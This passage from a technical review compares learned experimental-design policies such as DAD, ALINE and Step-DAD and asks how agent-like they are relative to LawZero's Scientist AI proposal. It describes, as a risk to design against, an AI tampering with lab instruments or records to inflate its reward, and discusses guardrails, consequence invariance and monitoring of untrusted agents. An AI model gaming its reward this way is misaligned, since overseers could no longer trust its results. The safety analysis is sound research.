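On the baskets, reinforcement learning did better than DAD both times. In 2022 its lower bound was higher than DAD's upper bound of 13.37. Blau and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because DAD's policies proposed baskets only from a narrow range near the middle, while theirs used the whole range. Kerrigan and colleagues identify a further problem. A participant who clearly prefers one basket gives an answer at the end of the scale, which reveals little, and DAD's usual gradient leaves out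 how changing the baskets would alter the chance of such an answer. The policy is therefore not trained to avoid these uninformative questions. When they trained DAD with a different gradient, it still did worse than reinforcement learning and its results varied widely between training runs, so exploration probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Tests outside the training conditions

In *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, Barlas and Salako (2025) compared REDQ with three other reinforcement learning algorithms and a combination of two of them, to see whether the choice of algorithm affects how well a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions. For each algorithm, they trained ten policies to find two sources with 30 measurements, then tested them with one to five sources.

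SUNRISE, an algorithm that trains several agents and favours designs whose value is high or uncertain, did best with two sources, gathering 11.84 nats, 4.4 more than random measurement. The lead over random measurement was only 1.3 nats with one source and 1.1 with five. The policies still beat random measurement with a number of sources they weren't trained for, but they lost much of their advantage. It is unclear how much of the decline comes from this mismatch, because the comparison includes no policy trained for five sources, and random measurement becomes more informative as sources are added.

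The choice of algorithm mattered less. The best and worst algorithms were less than half a nat apart with two sources and with five. The combined algorithm did best with one, three and five sources, but took about 30 hours to train, compared with 13 for REDQ.

Barlas and Salako also changed the model of the baskets problem by doubling one of its parameters. All five algorithms' policies gathered 1.3 to 1.4 nats less information than before. Randomly chosen baskets gathered about 1.5 nats less, so the experiments had become less informative and the policies kept their full advantage over random choice. A policy can therefore keep its advantage despite some errors in its training model but not others, and in these tests the kind of error mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

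### The case for a real difference

Foster and colleagues see a link between DAD and model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a model of its environment to plan or train. They say DAD is distinct in several ways, such as "the lack of observed rewards". A robot learning to walk can measure how far it got, and a website can count clicks. But in a real search, nobody can calculate DAD's score, because that would require knowing where the sources are.

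The deployed network therefore cannot improve by trial and error on real experiments. The outside world also contains no reward signal for it to tamper with, which removes a standard worry about reinforcement learning systems.

DAD also learns from richer information than a typical reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats the environment as a black box. Such an algorithm tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and has to infer from many trials which actions were good. DAD's optimizer can usually calculate which actions were good from the simulator's equations, without random trials.

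### Why the difference is smaller than it looks

Most of these points also hold for policies whose creators call their method reinforcement learning. Blau and colleagues' policies receive rewards only in simulation, those rewards depend on the same hidden θ, and the policies' weights are fixed in deployment. A chess program trained by self-play can also play a tournament without receiving rewards or changing its weights. The lack of observed rewards distinguishes training in simulation from learning during deployment, and reinforcement learning includes both.

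DAD is trained with a reinforcement learning gradient in some cases. When outcomes are yes-or-no answers, Foster and colleagues use the score-function gradient, better known as REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 as a method for reinforcement learning with neural networks. DAD's version has two terms. One raises the probability of outcome sequences that scored well, and the other accounts for the direct effect of the designs on the comparison with other values of θ. Kerrigan and colleagues show that if the policy chooses its designs at random from a learned distribution, the second term disappears, leaving the standard REINFORCE formula.

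DAD, trained with REINFORCE on both temporal discounting and the baskets, beat the reinforcement learning method on one and did worse on the other. If the gradient estimator determined whether a policy counts as reinforcement learning, the same network with the same objective would count when a participant answers yes or no, but not when she gives a number.

One remaining technical difference is that DAD, even with REINFORCE, requires knowing how the probability of an outcome changes with the design, while the algorithms used by Blau and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues do not. This limits the problems DAD can handle but doesn't change the objective, because sPCE is the expected return of the decision process. Kerrigan and colleagues reverse the usual classification and count the method of Blau and colleagues as a DAD method, since it takes the history as its state.

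However, two training methods that share an optimum can still produce different networks, because real training stops short of the optimum. For example, the policies that kept to the middle of the range of baskets had the same objective as those that used the whole range. The results of testing the behaviour of a policy trained one way may therefore not hold for a policy trained the other way.

### What "trained by reinforcement learning" settles

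DAD solves a reinforcement learning problem, often with a method that relies on an unusually well-understood simulator. We therefore can't argue that a design policy is safe because DAD is not reinforcement learning. A rule against reinforcement learning algorithms would exclude Blau and colleagues' policies but allow DAD's, even though both are trained to value early experiments for their later benefits.

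Calling a method reinforcement learning does not mean that its policy looks ahead. ALINE, a 2025 method that trains a policy and an inference network together, uses a policy gradient. But according to Kerrigan and colleagues, its formula credits each design only with its own immediate reward, so the policy is greedy.

The consequences are visible in an experiment where designs change the physical system. The experimenter applies a series of 50 twisting forces to a simulated pendulum to learn its mass and length. When the pendulum hangs at rest, its response to a push depends only on a combination of the two, so the experimenter has to get it swinging before the readings can distinguish mass from length. DAD gathered 3.95 nats and the reinforcement learning policy 3.89, while ALINE gathered 2.63, not much more than the 2.34 from random forces. (ALINE also had to choose from a limited set of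 candidate forces, which may have contributed to its lower result.) A fixed list of forces, optimized in advance, gathered 3.98, so bringing the pendulum into a useful state first required neither reinforcement learning nor any reaction to the results.

Calling a method reinforcement learning also doesn't determine what its reward measures. In location finding the reward is purely information, but the same algorithms accept other rewards. In a bachelor's thesis, *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning*, Asano (2022) trained policies to also take into account the effort experiments require, such as the distance a searcher has to travel between measurements. A designer could add a penalty for such effort to DAD's score too, if the penalty changes smoothly with the design. What the reward measures and how designs can affect the world are more informative about safety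 than the name of the training algorithm.

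## What have later policies added, and does it make them more like agents?

Several features separate DAD's network from what most people would call an agent. Its weights stay fixed during use, and it returns each design in a single pass, without searching through possible futures. It makes no predictions. Its only reward is for information, and it receives that reward only in simulation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers changed most of these features, usually one at a time and for practical reasons.

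### Retraining during the experiment

A DAD policy has to work for any history that might occur, but a real experiment produces only one, so *Step-DAD* retrains the policy during the experiment. The original policy chooses the first few designs. *Step-DAD* then calculates the posterior from the outcomes so far and resumes training with values of θ drawn from that posterior instead of the prior. If six readings suggest that a source lies in the north-east, for instance, the new training runs mostly simulate sources in that area. The retrained policy chooses the remaining designs.

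The method rests on a simple split of the total expected information:

I(π) = I₁(π) + E[I₂(π | h)]

I₁ is the information expected from the experiments before the pause. I₂ is the information expected from those after it, given the history h at that point. I₁ is fixed by the time of the pause, and the best policy for the remaining experiments depends only on the model and on h. Retraining can therefore ignore histories that did not happen.

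The table shows lower bounds on the information gathered, in nats, and the number of times training adjusted the weights.

| Problem | DAD | Step-DAD | Original training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, 10 measurements | 7.04 | 7.76 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Temporal discounting, 20 questions | 4.78 | 6.71 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparing baskets, 10 questions | 10.18 | 13.88 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

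Each Step-DAD figure comes from only 16 simulated experiments, but the differences are several times larger than the standard errors. Retraining worked best just after the midpoint, when there was enough data to narrow the posterior and enough experiments left to benefit. In the search for one source, pausing for about a minute to retrain was enough for a clear gain.

On the baskets problem, a fixed list of questions that a computer revised once, halfway through, yielded 13.01 nats. Most of the gain there seems to come from replanning, and a trained policy adds little. In the search, revising a fixed plan added only 0.03 nats, so the policy was needed.

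Unlike DAD, Step-DAD changes the network's weights in response to experimental outcomes. This is still not learning by trial and error in the usual sense, because the outcomes only determine which simulations the computer runs, and the reward comes from those simulations. The change does complicate testing, because the network that finishes an experiment is not the one that developers checked beforehand, and two participants who give different answers end up with different networks. So far, even the outcomes in the "live" experiments have come from a simulator.

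### Prediction and choice in one network

DAD chooses experiments but does not compute the posterior from their results, so an experimenter needs another method for that. *ALINE* does both with one transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Shared layers process the history, a list of candidate designs and a statement of what the experimenter wants to learn, then pass the result to two small output networks called heads. The inference head returns an approximate posterior for each unknown, and the acquisition head gives each candidate design a probability of being chosen next.

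As in Blau and colleagues' method, the policy's reward for an experiment is the rise in the log-probability of the true θ, but here the inference head supplies the probabilities. If the head wrongly lowers the probability of a participant's true discount rate after she answers, the reward is negative, even if a perfect statistician would have learned a lot from her answer.

The network can't increase its own reward through false confidence, because the simulator supplies the true θ and confidence in a wrong value lowers the reward. *ALINE* includes a proof that the policy's objective equals the true expected information gain minus the average error of the inference head, so in simulation the objective can never exceed the true gain.

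It can fall short, though, and this affects which experiments the policy learns to choose. Training favours experiments whose results the inference head can interpret over more informative ones whose results are harder to interpret. For example, ALINE's head describes each unknown separately and cannot represent a link between two of them. A measurement that reveals only the sum of two unknowns may be very informative, but it would earn little reward.

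The policy also influences the inference head. After a warm-up period with random designs, the inference head learns from histories that the policy produces, so it is trained most on the kind of data the policy tends to collect. Training also updates the whole network using the sum of the two heads' losses. Rewards for choosing experiments can therefore alter the layers that make predictions, whereas the Scientist AI's predictor is supposed to learn nothing from the consequences of its outputs.

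Zhao and colleagues build on ALINE and treat the reward as a fixed number when they update the policy, so that "the policy cannot raise its reward by altering the inference head". The policy and inference heads still share a transformer, and training the policy can presumably still change the shared layers.

In a search for one source with 30 measurements, ALINE gathered 8.91 nats of information, compared with 7.33 for DAD and 7.70 for Blau and colleagues' reinforcement learning policy. On the baskets, it gathered 14.37 nats, compared with 10.77 for DAD and 14.60 for the reinforcement learning policy. ALINE also trained three to five times faster than the reinforcement learning policy because its reward doesn't require thousands of comparison values.

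A user can change what ALINE tries to learn without retraining it, which is not possible with DAD. In a simulated test of perception, the experimenter varies the strength of a stimulus and the participant reports whether she noticed it. The network chooses stimuli close to her threshold when the target is the threshold, and very easy stimuli when the target is how often she makes mistakes through inattention, since poor perception can hardly explain a mistake on one of those. It is less clear whether ALINE looks ahead. *ALINE* describes the aim of training as the highest total reward over the whole series of experiments, but Kerrigan and colleagues read its formula as greedy.

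#### Separate networks with a common score

JADAI, the method of Bracher and colleagues, also trains prediction and choice together, but with three networks. A history network summarizes the experiments so far. An inference network uses the summary to produce samples from the posterior, and a policy network uses it to choose the next design. Training measures the inference network's error in recovering the true θ after each simulated experiment and adjusts all three networks to reduce it, so the policy network is again scored by the accuracy of the predictions. JADAI uses no reinforcement learning algorithm, since the optimizer calculates the effect of each design through the simulator's equations, as in DAD.

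The policy and the inference network share no weights, but both depend on the history network. Bracher and colleagues stop the policy's training from changing the history network through the summaries the policy receives, so the history network learns only from prediction errors. They did this to avoid a long, computationally demanding calculation, but it also makes the separation cleaner than ALINE's, with no obvious loss of performance. In the search for one source, JADAI gathered 9.62 nats of information, more than ALINE.

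A test with handwritten digits shows how much the choice of experiments can matter. The policy uncovers six small patches of a hidden image, and the inference network reconstructs the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, JADAI scored 0.97 and an earlier method, CoDiff, scored 0.83. With randomly chosen patches they scored 0.48 and 0.46, so JADAI's advantage comes almost entirely from its choice of patches. The first one or two usually reveal which digit is in the image, and later ones fill in the details.

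### Searching before each experiment

A trained policy cannot easily adapt to limits that did not exist during training. A mobile sensor may be able to move only a short distance between readings, or a laboratory's budget may shrink. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, handle such limits by adding a search before each experiment:

1. An ALINE policy suggests a design.
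2. A separate network, trained to approximate the posterior, helps generate a few outcomes that the design might plausibly have.
3. For each imagined outcome, the posterior network updates its estimate and the policy suggests a further design. This continues to a chosen depth and produces a tree of possible futures.
4. An optimizer adjusts all the designs in the tree together, to get the most information within the limits.
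5. The experimenter runs only the first design. When the real outcome arrives, the computer builds a new tree.

They tested the method on a version of the baskets problem in which large changes from one question to the next might confuse the participant. Each change in the number of goods uses up part of a budget, and the experiment ends when the budget is gone. With a budget of 100, ALINE gathered 4.46 nats of information and Blau and colleagues' policy gathered 4.93. The new method gathered 5.26 nats when it considered only the next question and 7.03 when it also considered the one after. Both versions of the new method use the same networks, so the difference between them is fairly direct evidence that looking ahead helps when experiments draw on a shared budget.

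Looking three questions further ahead gathered only 6.36 nats. The margins of error overlap, so the decline may be due to chance, but Guo and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. A deeper tree uses the approximate posterior repeatedly, so the posterior's errors accumulate. Search is also slow compared with trained policies. The best version took about 19 seconds on this problem, compared with 0.07 seconds for ALINE, and the time grows exponentially with tree depth.

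This method brings back the explicit planning that DAD was designed to avoid. It uses a model to compare possible futures, then takes the first step of the best plan, much as a chess program does. It also keeps track of resources such as the remaining budget. The weights stay fixed, however, and the system's objective is easier to inspect than a trained policy's because the objective and the limits are written in the code. An operator can forbid certain designs at any time, and the search will plan without them. With ALINE, an operator can only delete the forbidden designs from the list of candidates, which leads to histories unlike any in the network's training.

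### Adding knowledge after training

Experimenters usually know something before they start, and Zhao and colleagues built IMBUE to accept such knowledge. When they simply added old data to DAD's history instead, DAD did worse than random choice. An IMBUE user can describe her beliefs about each unknown as a histogram, or supply records from earlier participants. The network turns each histogram or record into an extra input, and a filter then drops any of these inputs that seem inconsistent with the outcomes so far.

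IMBUE learns from simulated examples how to use the extra inputs. In training, about 70% of the earlier records come from participants similar to the current one and the rest from unrelated participants. The simulator has each participant's true θ, so it can label which records the filter should keep.

On the baskets, IMBUE gathered 13.46 nats without outside knowledge. Records from five similar participants raised this to 13.93, and records from five unrelated ones lowered it only to 13.14. Adding the same unrelated records to ALINE's history lowered its total from 13.37 to 10.16. Without the filter, IMBUE still gathered 12.97 nats with the unrelated records, so most of the protection came from how the network receives the records and from training on a mixture of good and bad ones.

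These inputs let a user steer the policy only by changing what it treats as likely. They do not give it new goals or new ways to act. They are also not binding, because the filter may discard a user's stated belief when the data contradict it. That is sensible for a mistaken guess about a drug's absorption rate, but it makes a histogram an unreliable way to keep the policy away from certain experiments. The filter is also least reliable in the first few rounds, when it has little data to compare with the user's input.

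### A policy that seeks protein instead of information

The policies above all have rewards that measure what someone could learn. *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (Kobiela, Oyarzún and Gutmann, 2026) keeps most of DAD's structure but changes the reward.

In their main example, a laboratory inserts a foreign gene into the bacterium *E. coli* and wants as much of the resulting protein as possible. The design is how strongly to switch the gene on. If the setting is too low, the cell makes little protein, and if it is too high, the gene uses up resources the cell needs and production falls. The best setting depends on properties of the cell that vary between laboratories and that nobody knows exactly. The policy gets five experiments, and its reward is the total amount of protein they produce.

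The network trains in simulation, with new cell properties for each series of experiments. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it uses the history of the series to choose the next setting. It always starts with the same setting, then adjusts to the results. Across 1,000 simulated laboratories, its last three choices came close to the best possible setting. It also tended to produce more protein at every step than Bayesian optimization, a standard search method that had no model of the cell.

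This policy still gathers information, but only because knowing more about the cell leads to more protein later. Kobiela and colleagues contrast their aim with that of information-seeking methods, which may choose an experiment that reveals a lot about the cell but produces little protein. The new reward is also the amount of protein produced, which any laboratory can measure, whereas DAD's reward exists only in simulation. The policy doesn't receive its reward or learn from it after training, but a developer could continue training it on real results.

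In a second task, the bacteria's growth should also stay at or above a threshold. The reward favours settings close to the best one that meets this condition, but nothing strictly enforces the threshold, whereas Guo and colleagues' search treats its limits as constraints on the plan. In simulation, growth stayed near or above the threshold. In a third task, the policy tunes three genes that switch one another off in a ring, to make the amount of protein rise and fall at a chosen frequency. Its designs improved over the five steps but did not always reach the target.

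All these results come from synthetic data. No laboratory has reported growing bacteria according to the policy's choices, and Kobiela and colleagues say that differences between the simulator and real cells are an open problem.

### Language models rewarded for information

Kriz and colleagues' Twenty Questions player works with a known list of possible answers. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to answer open questions by searching for documents. To find out where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed, for example, their model first searches for the album and learns that the band is Buzzcocks, then searches for the band and learns that it formed in Bolton.

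The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and on how much the retrieved documents raise the model's own probability of the correct answer. For the second part, the training procedure samples answers from the model with and without the documents. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". This part of the reward is the log-probability of the correct group with the documents minus its log-probability without them.

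Hu and colleagues considered rewarding any fall in the model's uncertainty, but a misleading document can also make a model more certain. They therefore based the reward on the probability of the correct answer, which requires an answer key. ALINE gets its answer key from the simulator. A model trained in this way on open scientific questions would have neither an answer key nor a simulator.

With the information reward added, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks at the best of the five weights tested for that reward, compared with 29.9% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Across the five weights, the improvement ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 percentage points and did not rise or fall steadily as the weight increased, so the benefit looks real but its size is uncertain.

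The documents about Buzzcocks also show the value of looking ahead. Together they raised the probability of the correct answer by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the band's name helps little without the place where the band was formed. Similarly, the serial numbers of the test kits were useful only to someone who went on to use a kit.

This method resembles an everyday AI agent more than any other method here. One model writes out its reasoning, decides what to search for, answers the question and supplies the probabilities that determine its own reward. Unlike the design policies, it worked with real questions and documents. But reading a document doesn't change the document, and the tests involved no physical experiments.

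### What has changed since DAD

No method in the table below has every agent-like feature, but researchers are already combining these features. Guo and colleagues added search to an ALINE policy, and Kobiela and colleagues suggest retraining their policy during the experiment, as in Step-DAD. These additions mostly make a policy more capable or more flexible at pursuing its reward, but they don't determine what the reward measures. The genetic-circuit policy has the same entries as DAD in all four columns, yet it is the only design policy here whose reward depends on the state of the thing it experiments on.

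None of these trained policies has chosen real experiments in the published tests. Gautheron and colleagues' trivia quiz had human participants, but it used the conventional loop.

| Method | Changes weights in use | Searches ahead at run time | Shares weights with the predictor | Touches real experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | No | No | No | No, simulation only |
| *Step-DAD* | Yes | No | No | No, simulation only |
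| *ALINE* | No | No | Yes | No, simulation only |
| JADAI (Bracher and colleagues) | No | No | Partly, through the history network | No, simulation only |
| Online planning (Guo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Partly: the starting policy does, but the search uses a separate posterior network | No, simulation only |
| IMBUE (Zhao and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No, simulation only |
| Genetic-circuit policy (Kobiela and colleagues) | No | No | No | No, simulation only |
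| Document search (Hu and colleagues) | No | No tree of futures, but it reasons in text before each search | Yes, one model does both | No, but it retrieves real documents |

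## What does the Scientist AI proposal say about choosing experiments?

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal has its own method for choosing experiments, which scores each experiment by itself, not as part of a series. LawZero's 2026 texts concentrate on a predictor that never seeks new data, but this predictor could supply most of what an outside user needs to train a DAD-style policy.

### The world model and the estimator

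In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the Scientist AI into two parts. One of them, the world model, generates theories that could explain the observations it is given. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what, written in ordinary or formal language. The world model should generate each theory with a frequency equal to its posterior probability, which depends on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability.

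The estimator, which the 2025 proposal calls the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It should average over all the plausible theories instead of relying on the best one. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.7 gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.3 gives it a 20% chance. The estimator should return 0.69.

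There are too many theories to go through for each question, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the average, using examples that the world model generates. This is amortization, as in DAD. The estimator has no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer until someone retrains the network.

### GFlowNets and the 2023 plan

The method for choosing experiments builds on *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote. That paper proposes using GFlowNets to generate hypotheses and design experiments. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, such as a molecule from fragments, and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. If three molecules have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, the network should produce them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the time, whereas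 a standard reinforcement learning policy would learn to produce the first one every time.

This variety is useful when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. A program can estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, but a molecule that binds tightly may still be toxic, so chemists want several different candidates. Jain and colleagues report a test in which a GFlowNet found many more distinct kinds of high-scoring molecule than a reinforcement learning method did. They add that GFlowNets don't always find the highest-scoring candidates. The test used predicted binding as the reward, so its results aren't evidence about how well GFlowNets choose informative experiments.

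Jain and colleagues propose expected information gain as the reward for choosing experiments, possibly divided by the cost of the experiment. They write that estimates of this gain could "drive an experimental design policy". They describe DAD as a way to avoid a slow calculation before each experiment, but leave out its other main feature, training over a whole series of experiments. They mention planning sequences of experiments only in a footnote, as an option that takes even more computation.

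They also introduce Bayesian experimental design as a model of "a rational agent" that picks the experiment with the highest expected utility. Statisticians often justify a formula this way without implying that the software has goals. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal presents much the same calculation as a way to do without reinforcement learning agents.

### The 2025 experiment generator

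Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The Scientist AI forms theories from the existing data and suggests experiments that could tell them apart. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results are added to the data. The Scientist AI also acts as a guardrail, estimating the risk of harm to filter out dangerous or unethical experiments before they are suggested.

The suggestions come from the experiment generator, a GFlowNet that should propose an experiment more often the more information it is expected to provide. Training the generator means scoring a huge number of candidate experiments, and calculating each expected gain directly would be slow. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second network, here called the gain network, which predicts the gain from a description of the experiment. Its training examples come from a three-step recipe:

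1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The world model draws a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior.
3. The Scientist AI draws an outcome, on the assumption that the theory is correct and someone runs the experiment.

The estimator then gives two probabilities for the outcome, one assuming the theory and one averaged over all theories. The gain network is trained to predict the logarithm of their ratio.

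The test that is right 90% of the time shows why this works. In about nine out of ten examples, the outcome agrees with the sampled theory, and the target is 0.85 bits. In the rest it disagrees, and the target is −2.32 bits. The gain network receives only the description of the test, so it must make the same prediction in both cases. In the 2023 version of the method, training penalizes the squared error, so the best prediction is the average target, 0.53 bits. That average is the expected information gain, and the network learns it without anyone calculating an average for any single experiment. Jain and colleagues point out that one theory and one outcome per experiment are usually enough, provided the network generalizes across similar experiments.

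The trained gain network provides the reward for the generator. Suppose three experiments have expected gains of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 bits, and the reward equals the gain. The generator proposes the first two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time and the third never. Its proposals average 0.67 bits, less than the 0.8 bits from always choosing the best experiment. The variety is more useful to a laboratory that runs many experiments at once, since it would gain little from running a hundred copies of the same one. Variety also provides some protection if the gain network overestimates an experiment's gain.

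It is debatable whether this avoids reinforcement learning. The generator takes actions and learns from the reward it receives, and Jain and colleagues say GFlowNets share one weakness with "other reinforcement learning methods". The real differences are that a GFlowNet spreads its choices over many good options instead of seeking the best, and that the generator trains only on simulated outcomes, as DAD does.

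### Scoring one experiment at a time

In the 2025 proposal, a GFlowNet makes a sequence of choices to specify a single experiment, for example a chemical, then a dose, then a temperature. The reward is the information expected from that experiment alone, so the GFlowNet doesn't look ahead to later ones.

The generator can still adapt to results. New data change the theories in the world model, and therefore the expected gains. The gain network takes only the experiment's description as input, so it and the generator would then need further training. This is close to the conventional loop from the first section, with random sampling in place of a search for the best design. A DAD network, by contrast, needs no retraining between experiments.

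How much the lack of look-ahead matters depends partly on what counts as information. In the two-kit example, a generator rewarded only for information about the disease would never propose looking up the serial numbers. But Bengio and colleagues reward information about the theories that explain the data, and those theories could include which kit is faulty. Looking up the serial numbers would then be worth 1 bit, and using a randomly chosen kit only 0.5 bits, so even a greedy rule would start with the lookup.

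But a broad target also rewards learning irrelevant facts. If the theories also cover which of two warehouses the kits came from, finding that out is worth 1 bit as well, even if it has no bearing on the disease, so the generator can't distinguish it from useful preparation. A broad target probably also doesn't help when the first step has to change the physical system. In the pendulum experiment, the greedy policy did poorly even though its target included every unknown.

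People can provide some of the missing look-ahead, since they run the experiments and can decide to calibrate an instrument first. This is less practical for a series of 30 adaptive measurements, the kind of problem that trained policies handle well.

### Tampering and memory

Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI designing real experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". For example, it might propose a procedure that alters a laboratory's instruments or records so that the results look more informative than they are. They suggest excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiment and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans. A plan to change its own code would then have no effect in that world. They offer this as a design principle and do not report testing it.

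The Scientist AI proposal also explains how feeding the system's outputs and the resulting observations back into the next question could turn it into an agent. The proposal aims to avoid this, at least when people use the system in a purely non-agentic way. A design policy relies on the same kind of feedback, because its history is a list of its own past choices and their outcomes.

The proposal also warns that if someone asks the Scientist AI for a plan of action, the risks of goal-seeking could return even without a formal reward. A plan for a series of experiments is a plan of action, though its actions may be as limited as moving a sensor.

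### The free generator and the neutral estimator

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, pairs an estimator with a generator that produces hypotheses, arguments and questions, much as a reasoning language model does. This generator is different from the experiment generator described in 2025.

The generator is free to make misleading or even self-serving arguments, but the estimator assesses them, and the generator can act only with the estimator's approval. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. For example, if the generator argues that a meteor will strike the Earth, the estimator estimates the probability that it will. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so LawZero can concentrate its safety work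 on that component.

LawZero's main rule for keeping the estimator neutral is consequence invariance, which means that training must give the estimator no feedback about how its answers affect the world. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, the estimator could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. Under this rule, training rewards the estimator only for matching what the existing data support.

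Bengio and colleagues give this a mathematical form in their 2026 safety paper. If the prior treats two future outcomes as interchangeable, swapping them everywhere should leave the training process unchanged except for the swapped labels. A process that rewarded the estimator for bringing about one of the outcomes would fail this test, because the swap would change which predictors the process favoured.

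The estimator still has to model the effects of its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would train it on hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the estimator answered 20%. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

Consequence invariance also rules out training the estimator the way DAD trains a policy. Fornasiere and colleagues require a "myopic" training signal, one that depends only on the accuracy of the current answer, and exclude objectives based on future performance. DAD rewards an early choice for the information it makes possible later. A design policy would therefore have to be a separate network from the estimator.

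### Has LawZero dropped the experiment generator?

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the Scientist AI does not perform experiments and has no drive to learn anything beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories explain the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions instead of looking for an experiment to tell them apart. They add that users have no way to give it a drive to resolve the uncertainty.

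The first statement fits the 2025 proposal, in which people perform the experiments. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because the 2025 generator was meant to find experiments that distinguish between theories. Fornasiere and colleagues define the Scientist AI as the estimator and the generator together, so the second statement seems to apply to both. Read literally, it rules out any component rewarded for information.

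However, their point is about what the system wants, and a tool can suggest experiments without wanting the results. The experiment generator could be such a tool, called when a scientist needs a suggestion. The overview is also short and non-technical, and they don't say in it that they have abandoned the earlier plan.

Later texts from 2026 clarify the division but do not settle the question. In the safety paper, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed set of data, "and not to resolve uncertainty any further than that". New observations can enter only through a later training run. But they allow separate code, the scaffold, to use the predictor along with other tools, including an untrusted AI agent. They acknowledge that the resulting system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, likewise gives agency a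 legitimate role if it is in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

Bengio's talks focus more on guardrails than on experiments. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) mentions scientific research as one use but suggests that controlling untrusted agents may matter most for safety in the short term. The abstract of another of his talks, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, again gives monitoring AI agents as the example.

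LawZero has most likely narrowed its safety claims to the predictor and left the choice of experiments to whatever system surrounds it. That would be compatible with the 2025 generator, but also with a policy trained over a whole series of experiments.

### How an outside user could train a policy

To train a policy, DAD needs possible values of θ, sampled according to their current probability, and the probability of each outcome for a given θ and design. The Scientist AI is meant to provide both. In the 2025 version, the world model generates the theories. In the 2026 safety paper, the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the data, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. The posterior based on all existing data would serve as the policy's prior.

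Suppose a hospital wants to choose the times of ten blood samples to learn how quickly a new drug leaves the body. Its programmers could train a policy as follows:

1. They draw a theory from the Scientist AI, for example that the drug's concentration halves every three hours.
2. The policy network proposes a time for the first sample. The program asks the estimator how likely the concentration is to be above a certain level at that time if the theory is true. It draws a yes-or-no result with that probability and adds it to the history.
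3. The policy proposes the next time, and the process repeats until the history contains ten samples.
4. The program asks the estimator how likely the same ten results would have been under other theories, and calculates DAD's score.
5. An optimizer adjusts the policy to raise the average score.

The estimator doesn't need memory, because the program keeps the history and can include earlier samples in the question if they affect later ones. The experiments therefore need not be independent. Consequence invariance doesn't prevent training the policy with rewards, because it restricts only how LawZero trains the estimator. The estimator's weights stay fixed throughout, and all the rewards go to the policy.

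The number of probabilities the estimator would have to compute could be a serious obstacle. Bengio and colleagues would use a large neural network for the estimator, while DAD's test problems use simple formulas. Training on the hidden-source problem involved about 3 billion simulated measurements, each scored under 2,001 values of θ, for a total of about 6 trillion probabilities. An estimator computing a million probabilities a second would need ten weeks.

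The reward could be computed with less computation, because the estimator can also give the probability of the true theory after each result. The reward would be the rise in the logarithm of that probability, as in ALINE. With yes-or-no results, each simulated measurement would take two questions to the estimator, one to draw the result and one to score it. The total would fall to about 6 billion questions, which would take less than two hours at the same speed.

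This shortcut relies on the estimator's judgments about long simulated histories. As with ALINE, errors in those judgments can only lower the policy's average score in simulation. But errors in the outcome probabilities make the simulated world inaccurate, and the policy would learn to do well in that world rather than the real one. Another option is to use the estimator's answers to train a small simulator for one field. Bengio and colleagues suggest making similar narrow systems for other scientific uses.

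An outside user would probably also have to use a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as those of Blau and colleagues or Lim and colleagues. DAD's usual training needs access to the simulator's equations, which a user who can only send questions and receive probabilities doesn't have. That training also wouldn't work for designs described in words, such as which gene to switch off.

LawZero could restrict these questions. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions and none about how agents behave. The blood-sample questions would probably pass, but a question about which of two rewards a participant would choose might not. The guardrail would also check each answer before release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability, but the system withholds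 the answer because releasing it would carry a 30% risk of harm.

Even an approved policy would fit poorly into the scaffold, because LawZero wants any agency there to be in code that people can inspect. People could inspect the training program and the reward, but the trained policy's strategy would be in its weights, and reading the weights would not reveal why it chose a particular experiment.

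## Is a trained design policy an agent?

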